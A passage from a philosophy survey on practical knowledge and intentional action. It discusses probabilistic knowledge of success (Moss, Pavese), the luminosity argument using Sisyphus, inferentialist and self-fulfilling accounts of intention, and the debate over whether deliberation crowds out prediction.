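The two claims are independent, as Pavese stresses. One could accept that credences can be knowledge and still think they are partial attitudes towards simple propositions. Pavese uses only the claim about knowledge.

The claim about content faces the same objection as the belief-first view. Dorothy Edgington pointed out that a dog has no concept of probability. Moss (2020), in *Replies to Edgington, Pavese, and Campbell-Moore and Konek*, answers that a dog doesn't need one. At dinnertime Fido sits near the children because he thinks they are more likely than the adults to drop food. Philosophers often model an ordinary belief by a set of possible worlds without supposing that the believer must have the concept of a possible world. Moss thinks that a believer likewise doesn't need the concept of a probability space. This matters for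 action because animals and small children seem to do things intentionally, and Pavese wants to credit Fido with knowing that he is likely to bring back his bone.

Pavese is less sure that safety makes sense for probabilistic contents. Speakers sometimes use words such as "likely" to express a probabilistic belief and sometimes to state a fact about chances or a body of evidence. It is clear enough how a belief about chances could easily have been false, but less clear how a state that isn't about any such fact could easily have been false.

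On the belief-first view, it would be no surprise that credences could be knowledge. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) defends a similar view, on which credences are thoughts about how strongly the evidence supports something. Lennertz admits that it may seem mysterious how there could be a true answer to, say, how probable our evidence makes it that rain fell in Rome on a particular day two thousand years ago. He also discusses an objection from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of a certain huge prime number is 1 or 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't done the calculation, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. Yet she knows that her evidence settles the matter, because anyone could work out the digit by doing the arithmetic, so she thinks the evidential probability is either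 0 or 1, and certainly not 0.5.

Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50%, meaning that she lets this claim guide her actions without being committed to its truth. He leaves open whether this acceptance is itself her credence. Either way, it is hard to see how the acceptance could be knowledge, since someone who knows something is committed to its truth. So the view that makes it easiest to understand how a credence could be knowledge does not obviously extend to credences like Amy's.

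### What an agent must know about the means

Philosophers have traditionally explained what people do by their beliefs and desires. A man's thirst and his belief that there is water in the fridge explain why he reaches for a bottle, even if there isn't one. Pavese objects that this explains only his attempt. In an example she adapts from John Gibbons, Bobby plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses the button on a remote control. A security satellite intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, which happens to use a frequency that detonates the bomb. Bobby succeeds in killing his uncle, as he was trying to do, and he is right that pressing the button will do it, but he does not kill him intentionally. Pavese thinks this is because he does not *know* that pressing the button will do it. She adds that a good explanation of a success should also hold in similar situations, and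 a belief that is true only by luck would lead to failure in many of them.

If intentional action requires knowledge of the means, we need to say what this knowledge is. The agent need not know that she *will* succeed by taking the means, since Davidson's copier does not know that. Nor must she know that she would succeed in most cases, because a baseball player who fails 19 times out of 20 may still have hit the ball intentionally the other time. Pavese concludes that the agent must know that she *could* succeed by those means, and she understands "could" in terms of likelihood:

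If S successfully and intentionally does A, then S knows, of some means M, that S is sufficiently likely to do A by M.

The copier meets the condition if he knows that pressing hard is sufficiently likely to produce ten copies, where how likely is sufficient may vary with the task and the circumstances. In *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, Pavese (2021) applies this idea directly to the copier, and also to a woman who rigs a bomb to kill her uncle unless she wins a lottery with a trillion tickets. She can't know that she will lose, so she can't know that playing will set off the bomb, but she does know that it is sufficiently likely to. Pavese thinks that is enough for her to kill her uncle intentionally by playing.

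### Mary's fist, two basketball players and an archer

Setiya's patient appears in Pavese's 2020 paper as Mary, whose paralysed arm has recovered, though she does not fully believe that it has. She tries to clench her fist, and it closes. Since clenching a fist is a basic action, Pavese follows Setiya in treating the intention to clench it as the means. Mary must know that she is sufficiently likely to clench her fist by intending to. Setiya had suggested that Mary has enough confidence of success to make trying worthwhile. If Moss is right, this confidence can be knowledge, and Mary is no longer an example of someone who acts intentionally without any relevant knowledge.

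It is harder to say what makes Mary's credence true. Suppose it is 0.5. Her arm has in fact healed, so the chance that her fist will close when she intends it to is close to 1. If her arm had not healed, the chance would have been close to 0. Her credence doesn't match the chance in either case. It does fit her evidence, which doesn't settle whether the arm has healed. But if that is what makes it true, she knows how far her evidence supports success, not how likely she is to succeed. A doctor with a recent scan could tell her that she was almost certain to succeed.

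In a note to her 2021 essay, Pavese requires less, saying that Mary knows only that she *might* succeed. This is easier to defend, since Mary can know it without assigning the right probability to her success. But someone who buys a lottery ticket also knows that she might win, so this requirement rules out few agents other than those Pears ruled out, who are sure that they will fail.

Emma and John are basketball players with the same chance of making a three-point shot, the same record and the same evidence. John fully believes that he will make it. Emma is slightly less confident and does not fully believe that she will. Both score. If intentional action required an outright belief in success, John would have scored intentionally and Emma would not, which is hard to accept given how alike they are. Pavese replies that both have some confidence, based on the same evidence, and that this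 confidence can be knowledge in both cases.

They can't both know the exact likelihood, though. Suppose that each makes 40% of such shots, and that Emma's credence is 0.45 and John's is 0.95. Neither figure is right, but both credences fit the true content that the shot is at least 30% likely to go in. This may be all they need to know. John's belief that he *will* score is not knowledge, because he could easily have missed. So if he knows anything relevant, he knows what Emma knows, and, oddly, his extra confidence adds nothing to it.

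Archie, an expert archer, shoots as he would on any calm day and hits the target intentionally, though a gust of wind could easily have blown his arrow off course. His belief that shooting this way would hit the target is not safe, because the gust could easily have made it false. Pavese suggests that he has a conditional credence, a high degree of confidence that the arrow will hit the target if conditions are normal. That credence is safe, because even if a gust had made conditions abnormal, such a shot would still be likely to succeed in normal ones.

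Some invented numbers show how little this may tell Archie about his own shot. Suppose that he hits the target 90% of the time in still air and 10% of the time in a gust, and that a gust is as likely as not. His chance of hitting it today is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Archie may know the figure of 0.9 for still air without knowing this one. To apply the 0.9 figure to the arrow he is now shooting, he would have to know that the air will stay still, and he doesn't, because a gust could easily have come. He would have had the same conditional knowledge if a gust had come and he had missed. Isaac's conditional belief about his free throw was too easy to have for a similar reason. Pavese can still say that even a 0.5 chance makes Archie sufficiently likely to hit the target, but then his knowledge of that likelihood, not his conditional knowledge, meets her requirement.

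### Likely success and knowledge of what one is doing

Pavese turned to knowledge because she wanted to explain successes as well as attempts. She recognizes that probabilistic knowledge may not do this. Suppose Emma takes the same shot twice, knowing each time that it is sufficiently likely to go in, and only one goes in. She knew the same thing both times, so her knowledge can't explain why only one shot succeeded. Pavese (2021) argues that whatever explains an intentional action must depend on how things are, because an action isn't intentional unless it succeeds. She thinks knowledge meets this condition and belief doesn't. But if Emma knows only how likely she is to score, her knowledge guarantees only that she is likely to score.

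One could reply that we often explain events by what made them likely. We say that someone got lung cancer because he smoked heavily, although most heavy smokers don't get it. But Emma's success was likely because of her skill at shooting, and it isn't obvious that knowing how likely it was contributed anything more. Pavese has an answer because she is an intellectualist about know-how, meaning she thinks that knowing how to do something consists at least partly in knowing facts. On her view, Emma's skill partly consists in knowing that a certain way of shooting is sufficiently likely to work. This won't convince someone who thinks that Emma's skill is mainly in her arms and eyes.

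The phrase "sufficiently likely" also needs a standard. The baseball player can hit the ball intentionally with a chance of 1 in 20, but the player in Kirley's dice game does not win intentionally with a chance of 5 in 6. So no single probability separates intentional successes from lucky ones. Pavese isn't committed to one, because the standard can vary from task to task and because her principle states only a necessary condition. The dice player could know that he is sufficiently likely to win and still not win intentionally. But if we can find the standard for a task only by first deciding which successes at it are intentional, we can't use the principle to settle disputed cases, which is the same problem Shepherd and Carter had with the golfer.

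Pavese's principle concerns knowledge of a method, which is a more serious problem for an account of agential self-knowledge. Emma can know, while sitting on the bench, that she is sufficiently likely to score by shooting as she usually does. Her coach knows this too, but neither of them thereby knows what Emma is doing. Pavese conflates knowledge of a method with knowledge of what one is doing when she begins her 2021 essay with the claim that people can do something intentionally only if they know what they are doing. Her first example is that someone can intentionally kill a neighbour by opening the gas stove only if they know that the gas is likely to kill him. But this is knowledge about gas, and they would still have had it if they had not opened the stove.

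Moss's account leaves room for something closer to knowledge of what one is doing. The copier's credence that he is making ten copies could itself be knowledge. He would then know that he is *probably* making them, or that there is a fair chance that he is. But he could have inferred this from knowing outright that he is pressing hard and knowing how well that usually works. A colleague watching him could make the same inference, and Anscombe meant to exclude inference. So even if the copier's credence is knowledge, it may not be practical knowledge. Its being true, justified and safe doesn't settle the matter, because a spectator's credence could be all three.

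### Sisyphus and the dirty water

These objections concern agents who are unsure of success, but Sisyphus, whose mop water gradually turns filthy, has no doubts at first. Piñeros Glasscock's *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* uses him against the knowledge condition by adapting an argument of Timothy Williamson's about luminous conditions. A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Williamson argues that even feeling cold, which seems luminous, is not. Someone may start the morning cold and warm up so slowly that she can't tell any difference in how she feels from one moment to the next. Shortly before she stops feeling cold, she may still correctly believe that she is cold, but her belief is too close to being false to be knowledge.

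Sisyphus mops from noon to midnight, and Piñeros Glasscock shows that four claims about him can't all be true:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. Whenever he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them.
3. If he knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he is intentionally cleaning them a millisecond later.
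4. At midnight, he is not cleaning the floors.

By the second claim, Sisyphus knows at noon that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, and by the third, he is still doing so a millisecond later. If we repeat these two steps about 43 million times, we conclude that he is intentionally cleaning them at midnight, which contradicts the fourth claim. The first and fourth claims just describe the example, so we must reject either the second (the knowledge condition) or the third.

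The third claim is a margin for error. To defend it, Piñeros Glasscock compares Sisyphus to someone in a field full of fake barns who happens to point to the only real one and call it a barn. That person is right but doesn't know it, because he could easily have pointed to a fake. Sisyphus can't distinguish what he is doing at one moment from what he is doing a millisecond later. If he had stopped cleaning by then, his earlier belief would have been true by the same kind of luck.

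A defender of the knowledge condition could appeal to the openness of the progressive and say that Sisyphus *is* still cleaning the floors at midnight, though unsuccessfully. Piñeros Glasscock replies that someone in a desert can't be crossing a road if the nearest one is many kilometres away, whatever he intends, and that no one can be cleaning a floor with filth.

A better objection starts from Anscombe's idea that practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands. Perhaps Sisyphus's intention settles whether he is intentionally cleaning, so that when he gives up the intention, the action and the belief end together. His belief would then never be false, and he wouldn't need a margin for error. Piñeros Glasscock answers with another of Anscombe's examples, a man who directs the building of a house by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting reports. Suppose today's electrician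 carries out every order perfectly but all the other workers are disobedient or incompetent. The director is right about what the electrician is doing, but only because he happened to be giving orders to her. He can't learn from his orders whether his workers are reliable, just as Sisyphus can't learn from his intention how dirty the water is.

*Comment on Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018) raises a related doubt. Williamson's argument works only if finding out whether a condition holds doesn't affect whether it does. Someone can check whether she feels cold without warming herself up, but someone who pays attention to what she is doing may do it better. Piñeros Glasscock guards against this by supposing that Sisyphus concentrates fully on his mopping all day, so he never has to start paying attention.

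He argues that weaker requirements fail too. Davidson held that whenever people act intentionally, they know what they are doing under at least one description. But someone in a blindfold might keep moving her finger while a drug slowly paralyses it. At the last moment when she is still moving it, she may not know that she is, and there is no simpler description of her movement under which she is sure to know about it. She might know that she is *trying* to move it, but trying can fade as well. A tired woman who has agreed to keep moving her finger until she falls asleep passes gradually from trying to move it to merely thinking about moving it. Near the boundary between the two, she may be trying without knowing that she is.

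Piñeros Glasscock suggests that exercising one's will is an ordinary way of coming to know what one is doing, although in bad conditions one can act intentionally without that knowledge. He compares this to seeing, which is an ordinary way of coming to know about things even though someone in the field of fake barns can see the real barn without knowing that it is a barn.

### Knowing that one is acting, but not that one is acting intentionally

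In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese accept the argument but think it refutes only an unnecessarily strong requirement. They hold that someone who does something intentionally must know, by exercising her know-how, that she is doing it, but need not know that she is doing it *intentionally*. At noon, then, Sisyphus knows that he is cleaning the floors, and by the margin for error he is still cleaning them a millisecond later. But it doesn't follow that he is still cleaning them intentionally, so the reasoning can't be repeated for the next millisecond.

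On Beddor and Pavese's account, there is a last moment at which Sisyphus is cleaning the floors intentionally. A millisecond later he is still cleaning them, with the same mop and the same purpose, but he no longer knows it, so he is no longer doing it intentionally. They can accept this because they think that intentional action requires control, and that control requires knowing what one is doing. They support this with an example in which Artemis shoots an arrow at a lifelike papier-mâché deer. The arrow passes through the model and hits a real deer behind it. She had a justified true belief that she was shooting a deer, but she didn't know it, and she didn't shoot the deer intentionally.

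The reply doesn't avoid the contradiction if Anscombe was right that people can do some things, such as greeting someone, only intentionally. Beddor and Pavese imagine Diogenes greeting the souls who arrive in the Underworld, one each minute. He starts heartily at nine in the morning, grows more and more tired, and ignores the last arrival at midnight. If Anscombe was right, whenever he greets a soul he does so intentionally and so knows that he is greeting it. By the margin for error, if he knows that he is greeting one soul, he also greets the next. Repeating this reasoning 900 times leads to the conclusion that he greets the last soul, whom he ignores.

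Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that any action is essentially intentional. A taxi driver has tricked Glen, a visitor to a foreign country, into believing that people there greet one another by waving the left hand. In fact they wave the right, and waving the left is an insult. Glen means to wave his left hand but mixes up left and right and waves his right, so he greets his acquaintance by accident. Beddor and Pavese allow that greeting someone requires *some* intention, but they hold that the greeting itself can be unintentional.

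The example is persuasive about greeting, but some actions are harder to do by accident. It is hard to see how anyone could unintentionally *try* to do something. And if "cleaning the floors intentionally" describes something Sisyphus is doing, he can't be doing *that* unintentionally. Beddor and Pavese's own requirement would then imply that he knows he is cleaning the floors intentionally, which brings back the strong requirement they gave up. To avoid this, they need a reason to deny that adding "intentionally" gives a description of a further action.

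Their requirement is also too strong for the copier, who does not know that he is making ten copies. They suggest either denying that he makes them intentionally or requiring only that he know he is taking some possible means to making them. The second option is close to Pavese's view about likelihood.

### Analysis: a credence that falls step by step

Piñeros Glasscock and his critics disagree about whether Sisyphus knows outright that he is cleaning. Their argument can be extended, though they don't consider this, to the weaker requirement that he have probabilistic knowledge. Suppose his credence that he is cleaning falls evenly from 1 at noon to 0 at midnight, and always matches how likely his evidence makes it. At six o'clock it is 0.5. If Moss is right, he may then know that it is about 50% likely that he is cleaning. By the margin for error, it is still about 50% likely a millisecond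 later. But it doesn't follow that he *is* cleaning then, so the argument fails at its first step.

The word "about" is needed here. If Sisyphus knew that the likelihood was exactly 0.5, it would still have to be exactly 0.5 a millisecond later, when in fact it is slightly lower. But he can know that it is between 0.45 and 0.55, and as it gets closer to 0.45, he can know instead that it is between 0.4 and 0.5. So throughout the day he can know something about how likely it is that he is cleaning.

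Williamson's second version of his argument, which Piñeros Glasscock also uses, concerns confidence rather than belief. Near the boundary, a person's confidence is either too low for knowledge or higher than her situation warrants. Moss can reject the claim that confidence can be too low for knowledge, since low confidence can be knowledge that something is unlikely.

A falling credence escapes the argument only because it isn't knowledge that Sisyphus is cleaning. Right up to midnight, he still knows how likely it is that he is cleaning, even though by then he knows that he almost certainly is *not*. If this kind of knowledge were enough, the requirement would rule nothing out. A useful requirement has to specify how likely success must be, as Pavese's does with "sufficiently likely".

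Suppose that the standard for mopping is 0.3. On the figures above, the likelihood that Sisyphus is cleaning falls to 0.3 at 8:24 p.m. But knowing that it is at least 0.3 requires a margin for error. If the likelihood must be at least 0.31 for him to know this, he stops knowing it at about 8:17. For the next seven minutes he is still sufficiently likely to be cleaning the floors, and he may in fact be cleaning them, with the same skill and the same intention. But he no longer knows that he is sufficiently likely to be cleaning them, so on Pavese's principle he is not cleaning them intentionally. This is the same kind of sudden change that Beddor and Pavese had to accept.

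A contradiction also returns if we add an assumption that many people would find natural. Suppose that someone is doing a thing intentionally if she means to do it, has the skill, is doing it and is sufficiently likely to succeed. Suppose also that the water is a little cleaner than Sisyphus's evidence suggests, so that he is still cleaning at half past eight. At the last moment when he is sufficiently likely to be cleaning, he meets all the conditions, so he is cleaning intentionally. Pavese's principle then implies that he knows that he is sufficiently likely to be cleaning. The margin for error implies that he is still sufficiently likely to be cleaning a millisecond later, which contradicts the supposition that this was the last such moment. Pavese would reject the added assumption because she thinks that acting intentionally also requires knowledge, but she then has to accept those seven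 minutes.

Saying that "sufficiently likely" is vague would not help much. There would then be no exact minute at which Sisyphus stopped cleaning intentionally, but a defender of outright knowledge could have said the same, because "cleaning" is vague too. Alternatively, actions might be more or less intentional, much as Goldstein thinks that intentions come in degrees. Sisyphus's cleaning would then become gradually less intentional as his credence fell. But a very doubtful copier who gets his ten copies would have made them only slightly intentionally, whereas Davidson thought that he was *certainly* making them intentionally.

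## Deciding and predicting as sources of confidence

Since a watching neighbour can be just as confident as the painter that he is painting the shutters green, anything special about the painter's knowledge must come from how he became confident. An obvious suggestion is that he became confident by deciding to paint them, whereas the neighbour can only predict what he will do.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons that bear on each. The student in Anscombe's example would base a prediction that she will fail her exam on how little she has studied, but would base a decision to fail it on her wish to impress someone. That wish isn't evidence about the result, so it is unclear how a view of the future that rests on it could be knowledge.

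### Wishful thinking

*Acting as a Reason* sets out an objection to doxasticism that the philosopher H. P. Grice drew from this difficulty. Suppose that Daniel hasn't decided whether to go to the wedding, and nothing he knows makes it more likely that he will go than that he won't. He thinks of the old friends he would see there and decides to go. If his intention is a belief that he will be there, he has formed a belief without enough evidence because he wanted it to be true. Coming to believe in this way that the day will be sunny would be wishful thinking. But it is normally rational to decide to do what one most wants to do. So doxasticists must either say that an ordinary decision is irrational or explain why wishful thinking is "licensed" in this one case.

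Partial doxasticists face the same objection. If Daniel raises his credence that he will go to the wedding from 0.5 to 0.9 only because he would enjoy it, he is no more reasonable than someone who becomes more confident of good weather only because they would enjoy it.

### Inferring the action from the intention

Grice's alternative, which Sarah Paul has developed, is that people infer what they will do from what they intend. Daniel knows that he intends to go to the wedding and that he usually does what he intends, so he concludes that he will be there. His wish to see his friends explains why he formed the intention, but it isn't one of his premises.

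Suppose he is 98% confident that he intends to go, since he may have mistaken an inclination for a decision. He is 90% confident that he will be there if he does intend to go, and 2% confident that he will be there if he doesn't, because his family might still talk him into it. His credence that he will be there should then be

(0.98 × 0.9) + (0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.88

Even if he were certain of his intention, his confidence would rise only to 0.9. To be more confident than that, he would need better evidence that he does what he intends.

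An inference of this kind therefore leads naturally to a credence. It isn't enough by itself for belief, though inferentialists usually describe the conclusion as a belief and Daniel may well say flatly that he will be there. On a threshold view with t at 0.9, his credence of 0.88 is slightly too low. And if Buchak is right that statistics can support a high credence without supporting belief, Daniel's record of keeping to his plans may never be enough for him to believe that he will be there.

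The same method gives different results for different agents. The painter, brush in hand, might put the chance that he is painting, given that he intends to, at 0.999. The copier might put his chance of making ten copies at 0.3, though he is just as sure of his intention. An advantage of the inferential account is that it explains why one man is certain and the other doubtful without supposing that they know their own actions in different ways. It can also explain why some people act intentionally without knowing what they are doing, since they may lack the evidence or not draw the conclusion.

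Suppose the friend who wants to share a room with Daniel is 60% confident that he intends to go to the wedding, and agrees with him about everything else. Her credence that he will be there is then about 0.55. If he tells her that he has decided to go, and she trusts him completely, her credence can rise to 0.88, the same as his. On this account, Daniel's only advantage was that he knew his own mind, and he can remove it by telling her. *Acting as a Reason* calls this disappointing, because it gives up the idea that practical knowledge helps to bring about what is known. Daniel's knowledge that he is going is only a by-product of the intention that gets him there.

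The inference also assumes that Daniel can know what he intends. Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* describes a dispute about how he could know this. Empiricists say that his knowledge rests on introspection or some other reliable process. Agentialists say that he is entitled to his judgements about his own intentions because he is a rational agent, who has to keep track of his attitudes to revise them. Gertler defends empiricism, arguing that people can know their attitudes empirically and still change them directly in response to reasons. An inferentialist can take either side. But if the agentialists are right, people have a warrant for judgements about their intentions that isn't evidence, and one may wonder why a similar warrant shouldn't cover their actions too.

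### Expectations that make themselves true

Velleman accepts that an intention is a belief formed without prior evidence, but he thinks it is reasonable because it makes itself true. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes the decision theorist Jim Joyce's summary of the idea: if someone is sure that believing something will make it true, and that believing the opposite will make the opposite true, she may believe whichever she likes, because her evidence will support the belief once she holds it. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom.

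Suppose Daniel has a 95% chance of going if he expects to go and a 5% chance if he expects to stay at home. He would have good evidence for either expectation as soon as he formed it. His evidence doesn't favour one over the other, so he can choose between them based on his wish to see his friends. He can't choose what to expect of the weather in this way, because his expectations don't affect it.

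Rae Langton replies that this turns every decision into a leap of faith. Before Daniel forms the belief, he has no evidence that he will go. He knows only that he *would* have evidence if he believed it, and the usual standards for belief require the evidence to come first. How serious this objection is depends on what those standards are for. If they exist to protect people from false beliefs, Daniel hardly needs them here, because whichever belief he forms will very probably be true. If his intention is a belief, waiting for the evidence would also leave him unable to decide.

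Velleman's answer helps less when the action is difficult. Suppose a smoker has a 30% chance of quitting if she expects to succeed and a 2% chance if she doesn't. Expecting to succeed greatly improves her chances but doesn't make success likely. If she believes outright that she will quit, that belief gives her evidence for a credence of only 0.3.

### Know-how and entitlement

Setiya appeals to know-how to explain the warrant. On his view, someone who knows how to bake bread may come to believe that she will bake some without prior evidence that she will, because know-how is itself a kind of knowledge. If she doesn't know how, he thinks she should intend only to try, or to learn. *Acting as a Reason* objects that a person can rationally intend to dance the tango at her wedding before she knows how. Setiya could perhaps answer that she already knows how to find a teacher.

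Paul's criticism is harder to answer. Suppose a cook knows how to make bread and how to make soup, but has time for only one. Her know-how gives her no more reason to believe that she will make bread than that she will make soup. She decides on bread because she prefers it. So her preference, not her know-how, explains why she believes she will make bread rather than soup, which is what Grice complained of.

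The cook's know-how supports the claim that she will probably make whichever dish she decides on. This corresponds to Daniel's 90% confidence that he will be at the wedding if he intends to go. Inferentialists treat such a claim as a premise. Setiya holds instead that the cook must have the know-how for her belief to be warranted, whether or not she thinks about it. On his view, she doesn't need to go through a piece of reasoning that few people seem to go through, but she isn't entitled to more confidence than that reasoning would have given her. Pujols knows how to hit a baseball if anyone does, but he still isn't entitled to believe outright, as the pitcher winds up, that he will get a hit.

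Other philosophers think that people need no special grounds for relying on themselves. Hieronymi suggests that we are entitled by default to rely on our own agency. Until something shows us wrong, we may move directly from the reasons for doing something to a view of the future in which we do it. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, similarly argues that when it is up to us whether we do something, we don't have to predict our action by treating our intention as evidence, and typically don't.

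Yannig Luthra has tried to derive such an entitlement from the demands that practical reason makes on us. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, illustrates the argument with the example of a man who could never be warranted in believing that his heart was beating exactly 80 times a minute. Nobody could require him to keep it beating at that rate. But we are required to act on our practical reasoning, so we must be able to have warranted beliefs about whether we are doing so. Lam argues that this neither proves that we have the entitlement nor explains it. If a man would certainly have called his friend had he been alive, his silence is evidence that he is dead, but it doesn't explain how he died. Similarly, the fact that agents need a warrant doesn't explain what gives them one.

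People who make difficult resolutions often have a long record of failure, so an entitlement that lasts only until something shows that we are wrong is also of little use to them.

### Resolving against the odds

Suppose the smoker learns that only one in five people like her who resolve to quit succeed. The inferential method gives her a credence of 0.2 that she will quit. Berislav Marušić, who defended strong cognitivism with Schwenkler, asks how someone in her position can sincerely resolve or promise to do what the evidence suggests she won't do. He calls this the problem of difficult action.

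His solution, as Hieronymi reports it, is that she should use the evidence to plan and not to predict. She can tell from the figure how hard it will be to give up, so she might throw out her ashtrays and stay away from friends who smoke. A bookmaker would conclude that she will probably fail, but she needn't draw that conclusion herself.

This is partly right, because whether she smokes is still up to her. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), White imagines a friend who comes into some money and announces that he will gamble it away. The friend agrees that there are better uses for it, but explains that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks the friend shows a kind of bad faith by speculating about his own conduct when he ought to be deciding what to do. The smoker would make a similar mistake if she read the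 statistics and lit a cigarette because of them.

Hieronymi agrees that an agent should plan around the evidence but thinks that she may also use it to predict what she will do. Sometimes the obstacle is that an agent can't count on herself to act, even when the action isn't hard. Professor Procrastinate, a stock figure in this literature, accepts invitations to write reviews and then doesn't write them. Writing one might take him no great effort if he could count on himself to sit down and do it. If he treats his record merely as a sign that he must try harder, he is likely to let the editor down again. He would do better to bet someone that he will finish on time, or to decline the invitation.

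Hieronymi seems to be right about knowledge. Suppose that the smoker believes outright that she will give up, and she does. Four out of five people with the same evidence and resolve would have had a false belief. If her precautions set her apart from those who fail, they are evidence that she will succeed, and they should make her doctor more confident too. If they don't, she was lucky to be right. So even if Marušić has explained how she can make the resolution without being irrational or insincere, he hasn't shown that she knows she will keep it.

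### Knowledge that consists in intending

All these accounts assume that if people gain knowledge by deciding, they do so by gaining a belief or a credence. Campbell rejects that assumption in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*. On Campbell's reading of Anscombe, practical knowledge involves an intention, as ordinary knowledge involves a belief. Campbell defends the idea by adapting John Hyman's theory that to know a fact is to be able to use it as a reason. A person has this ability because of what she believes in the case of ordinary knowledge, and because of what she intends in the case of practical knowledge.

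If this is right, Grice's charge of wishful thinking no longer applies, since it isn't wishful to *intend* to do something because one wants to. An intention also doesn't need evidence to make it match the facts, because when the two don't match, the mistake is in what the agent did, as with Anscombe's shopping list.

Campbell can also explain why practical knowledge covers some descriptions of an action and not others. A woman may know both that she is drinking her coffee and that she is spilling some of it. She intends to drink it but doesn't intend to spill it, so only her knowledge of the drinking is practical. If both pieces of knowledge were simply beliefs, we would need another explanation of the difference.

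Lam objects that agents have the beliefs anyway. The woman surely *believes* that she is drinking her coffee, and her belief seems warranted without observation. Lam thinks that adding a second kind of knowledge, which consists in intending, doesn't help explain what warrants the belief.

Campbell needn't deny that she has the belief, and thinks Anscombe expected both kinds of knowledge to be present when an action goes well. Still, the objection matters for anyone who wants to know where an agent's confidence comes from. The painter decides whether to keep the ladder until tomorrow based on how confident he is of finishing today. His intention to finish can't determine how confident he is, because he could have the same intention with a credence of 0.7 or 0.99. Perhaps Campbell could accept the inferentialists' account of the credence. The painter's practical knowledge would then consist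 in his intention, while his credence would be an ordinary estimate based partly on knowing that he has that intention.

It is less clear that an intention always provides the ability Hyman describes. Suppose the copier intends to make ten copies and is in fact making them, but doubts that he is succeeding. He isn't in a position to use the fact that he is making ten as a reason to promise a copy to each of ten colleagues. Campbell thinks such cases show less than people usually suppose, and refers to Thompson's treatment of them. But Thompson's reply doesn't cover a copier who has only one attempt, and on Hyman's theory that copier's lack of confidence seems to prevent him from knowing that he is making ten copies.

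### Betting on one's own choice

Once Daniel has decided, he can have some degree of confidence that he will go to the wedding. According to several decision theorists, he can't have any while he is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among several options must regard each as a serious possibility, and so can't fully believe that she will take a particular one. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign any probability to taking one option rather than another. Levi supports the strong thesis with an argument about betting.

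Suppose that going to the wedding is worth 10 to Daniel and staying at home is worth 6. While he is choosing, someone offers to sell him, at price P, a bet that pays 5 if he goes and nothing if he stays. He now has four options, since he can go or stay, with or without the bet.

| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the wedding | 15 − P | 10 |
| Stay at home | 6 − P | 6 |

The argument then runs as follows:

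1. At any price below 5, going and accepting the bet is worth more than 10, which makes it the best of the four options.
2. Daniel should therefore be willing to pay anything up to 5 for a bet that pays 5.
3. If we measure his credence by the highest price he would pay, divided by the prize, his credence that he will go is 5/5, or 1.
4. So he is certain that he will go. By the weak thesis, staying at home is then not really one of his options.
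5. The same reasoning removes every option that he thinks inferior, in any choice he faces. Principles of rational choice would never have anything left to rule out.

Levi avoids this result by denying that Daniel's betting rates express credences about his options. He says that such credences would be useless, because Daniel couldn't use them to work out what to do, but he doesn't say that having them would be incoherent. Wolfgang Spohn had already argued that such credences play no role in deliberation.

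The argument depends on Daniel's ability to decide whether he wins. If his credence that he would go were 0.7, a bet paying 5 if he goes ought to be worth 3.50 to him. But he could sensibly pay 4.50 for it and then guarantee a win by going. A big enough prize would get him to the wedding even if he would otherwise rather stay at home. Liu and Price conclude that such a bet shows what he prefers rather than how confident he is. They find the same idea in Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the definition of credence by betting. Ramsey remarked that when we deliberate, we aren't trying to discover whether we will act, because it is in our power to act or not.

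### Joyce, Hájek and a walk at 7:30

Joyce replies that the betting argument shows only that these credences are hard to measure. This seems right, since Eriksson and Hájek's monk has a credence about Everest that no bet could reveal. Joyce agrees with Levi that nobody should do something *because* she is likely to do it, so an agent's credence about what she will do must play no part in working out what her options are worth. But he thinks it has another role. As she deliberates and comes to see one option as better than the others, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Joyce argues that because her confidence is self-fulfilling in Velleman's sense, it isn't wishful, and that she may set aside any other evidence about what she is likely to do.

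Liu and Price think the disagreement is largely about words. Joyce describes a growing credence where Ramsey would describe an intention that is still forming. Both accept that an agent who is making up her mind isn't weighing evidence about what she will do.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis. He argues that gaps in a person's credences cause trouble for basic principles of probability theory, and that on Levi's view a gap opens whenever anyone deliberates. One gap can also lead to others. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. An onlooker can have both credences, even though Hájek has better evidence about himself than the onlooker.

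Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common and harmless. Miss Marple was 75% confident this morning that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is still thinking over. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, but she doesn't have a new credence yet. Liu and Price think that choosing also opens a gap, because of the transparency that Moran describes. They imagine a guest-house owner asking a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he *expects* to order toast. The guest can answer the second question only by answering the first, and he answers the first by deciding.

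Hieronymi thinks that a person can be deciding whether to do something while confidently predicting that she will. Suppose a woman pays neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she looks outside and decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks that she may as well go, and she goes. In a more ordinary case, a woman expects to adopt a child because her best friend is certain that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement. But she hasn't yet made this momentous decision. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, she doesn't need to suspend her prediction. If anything, she will become surer that her friend knows her well.

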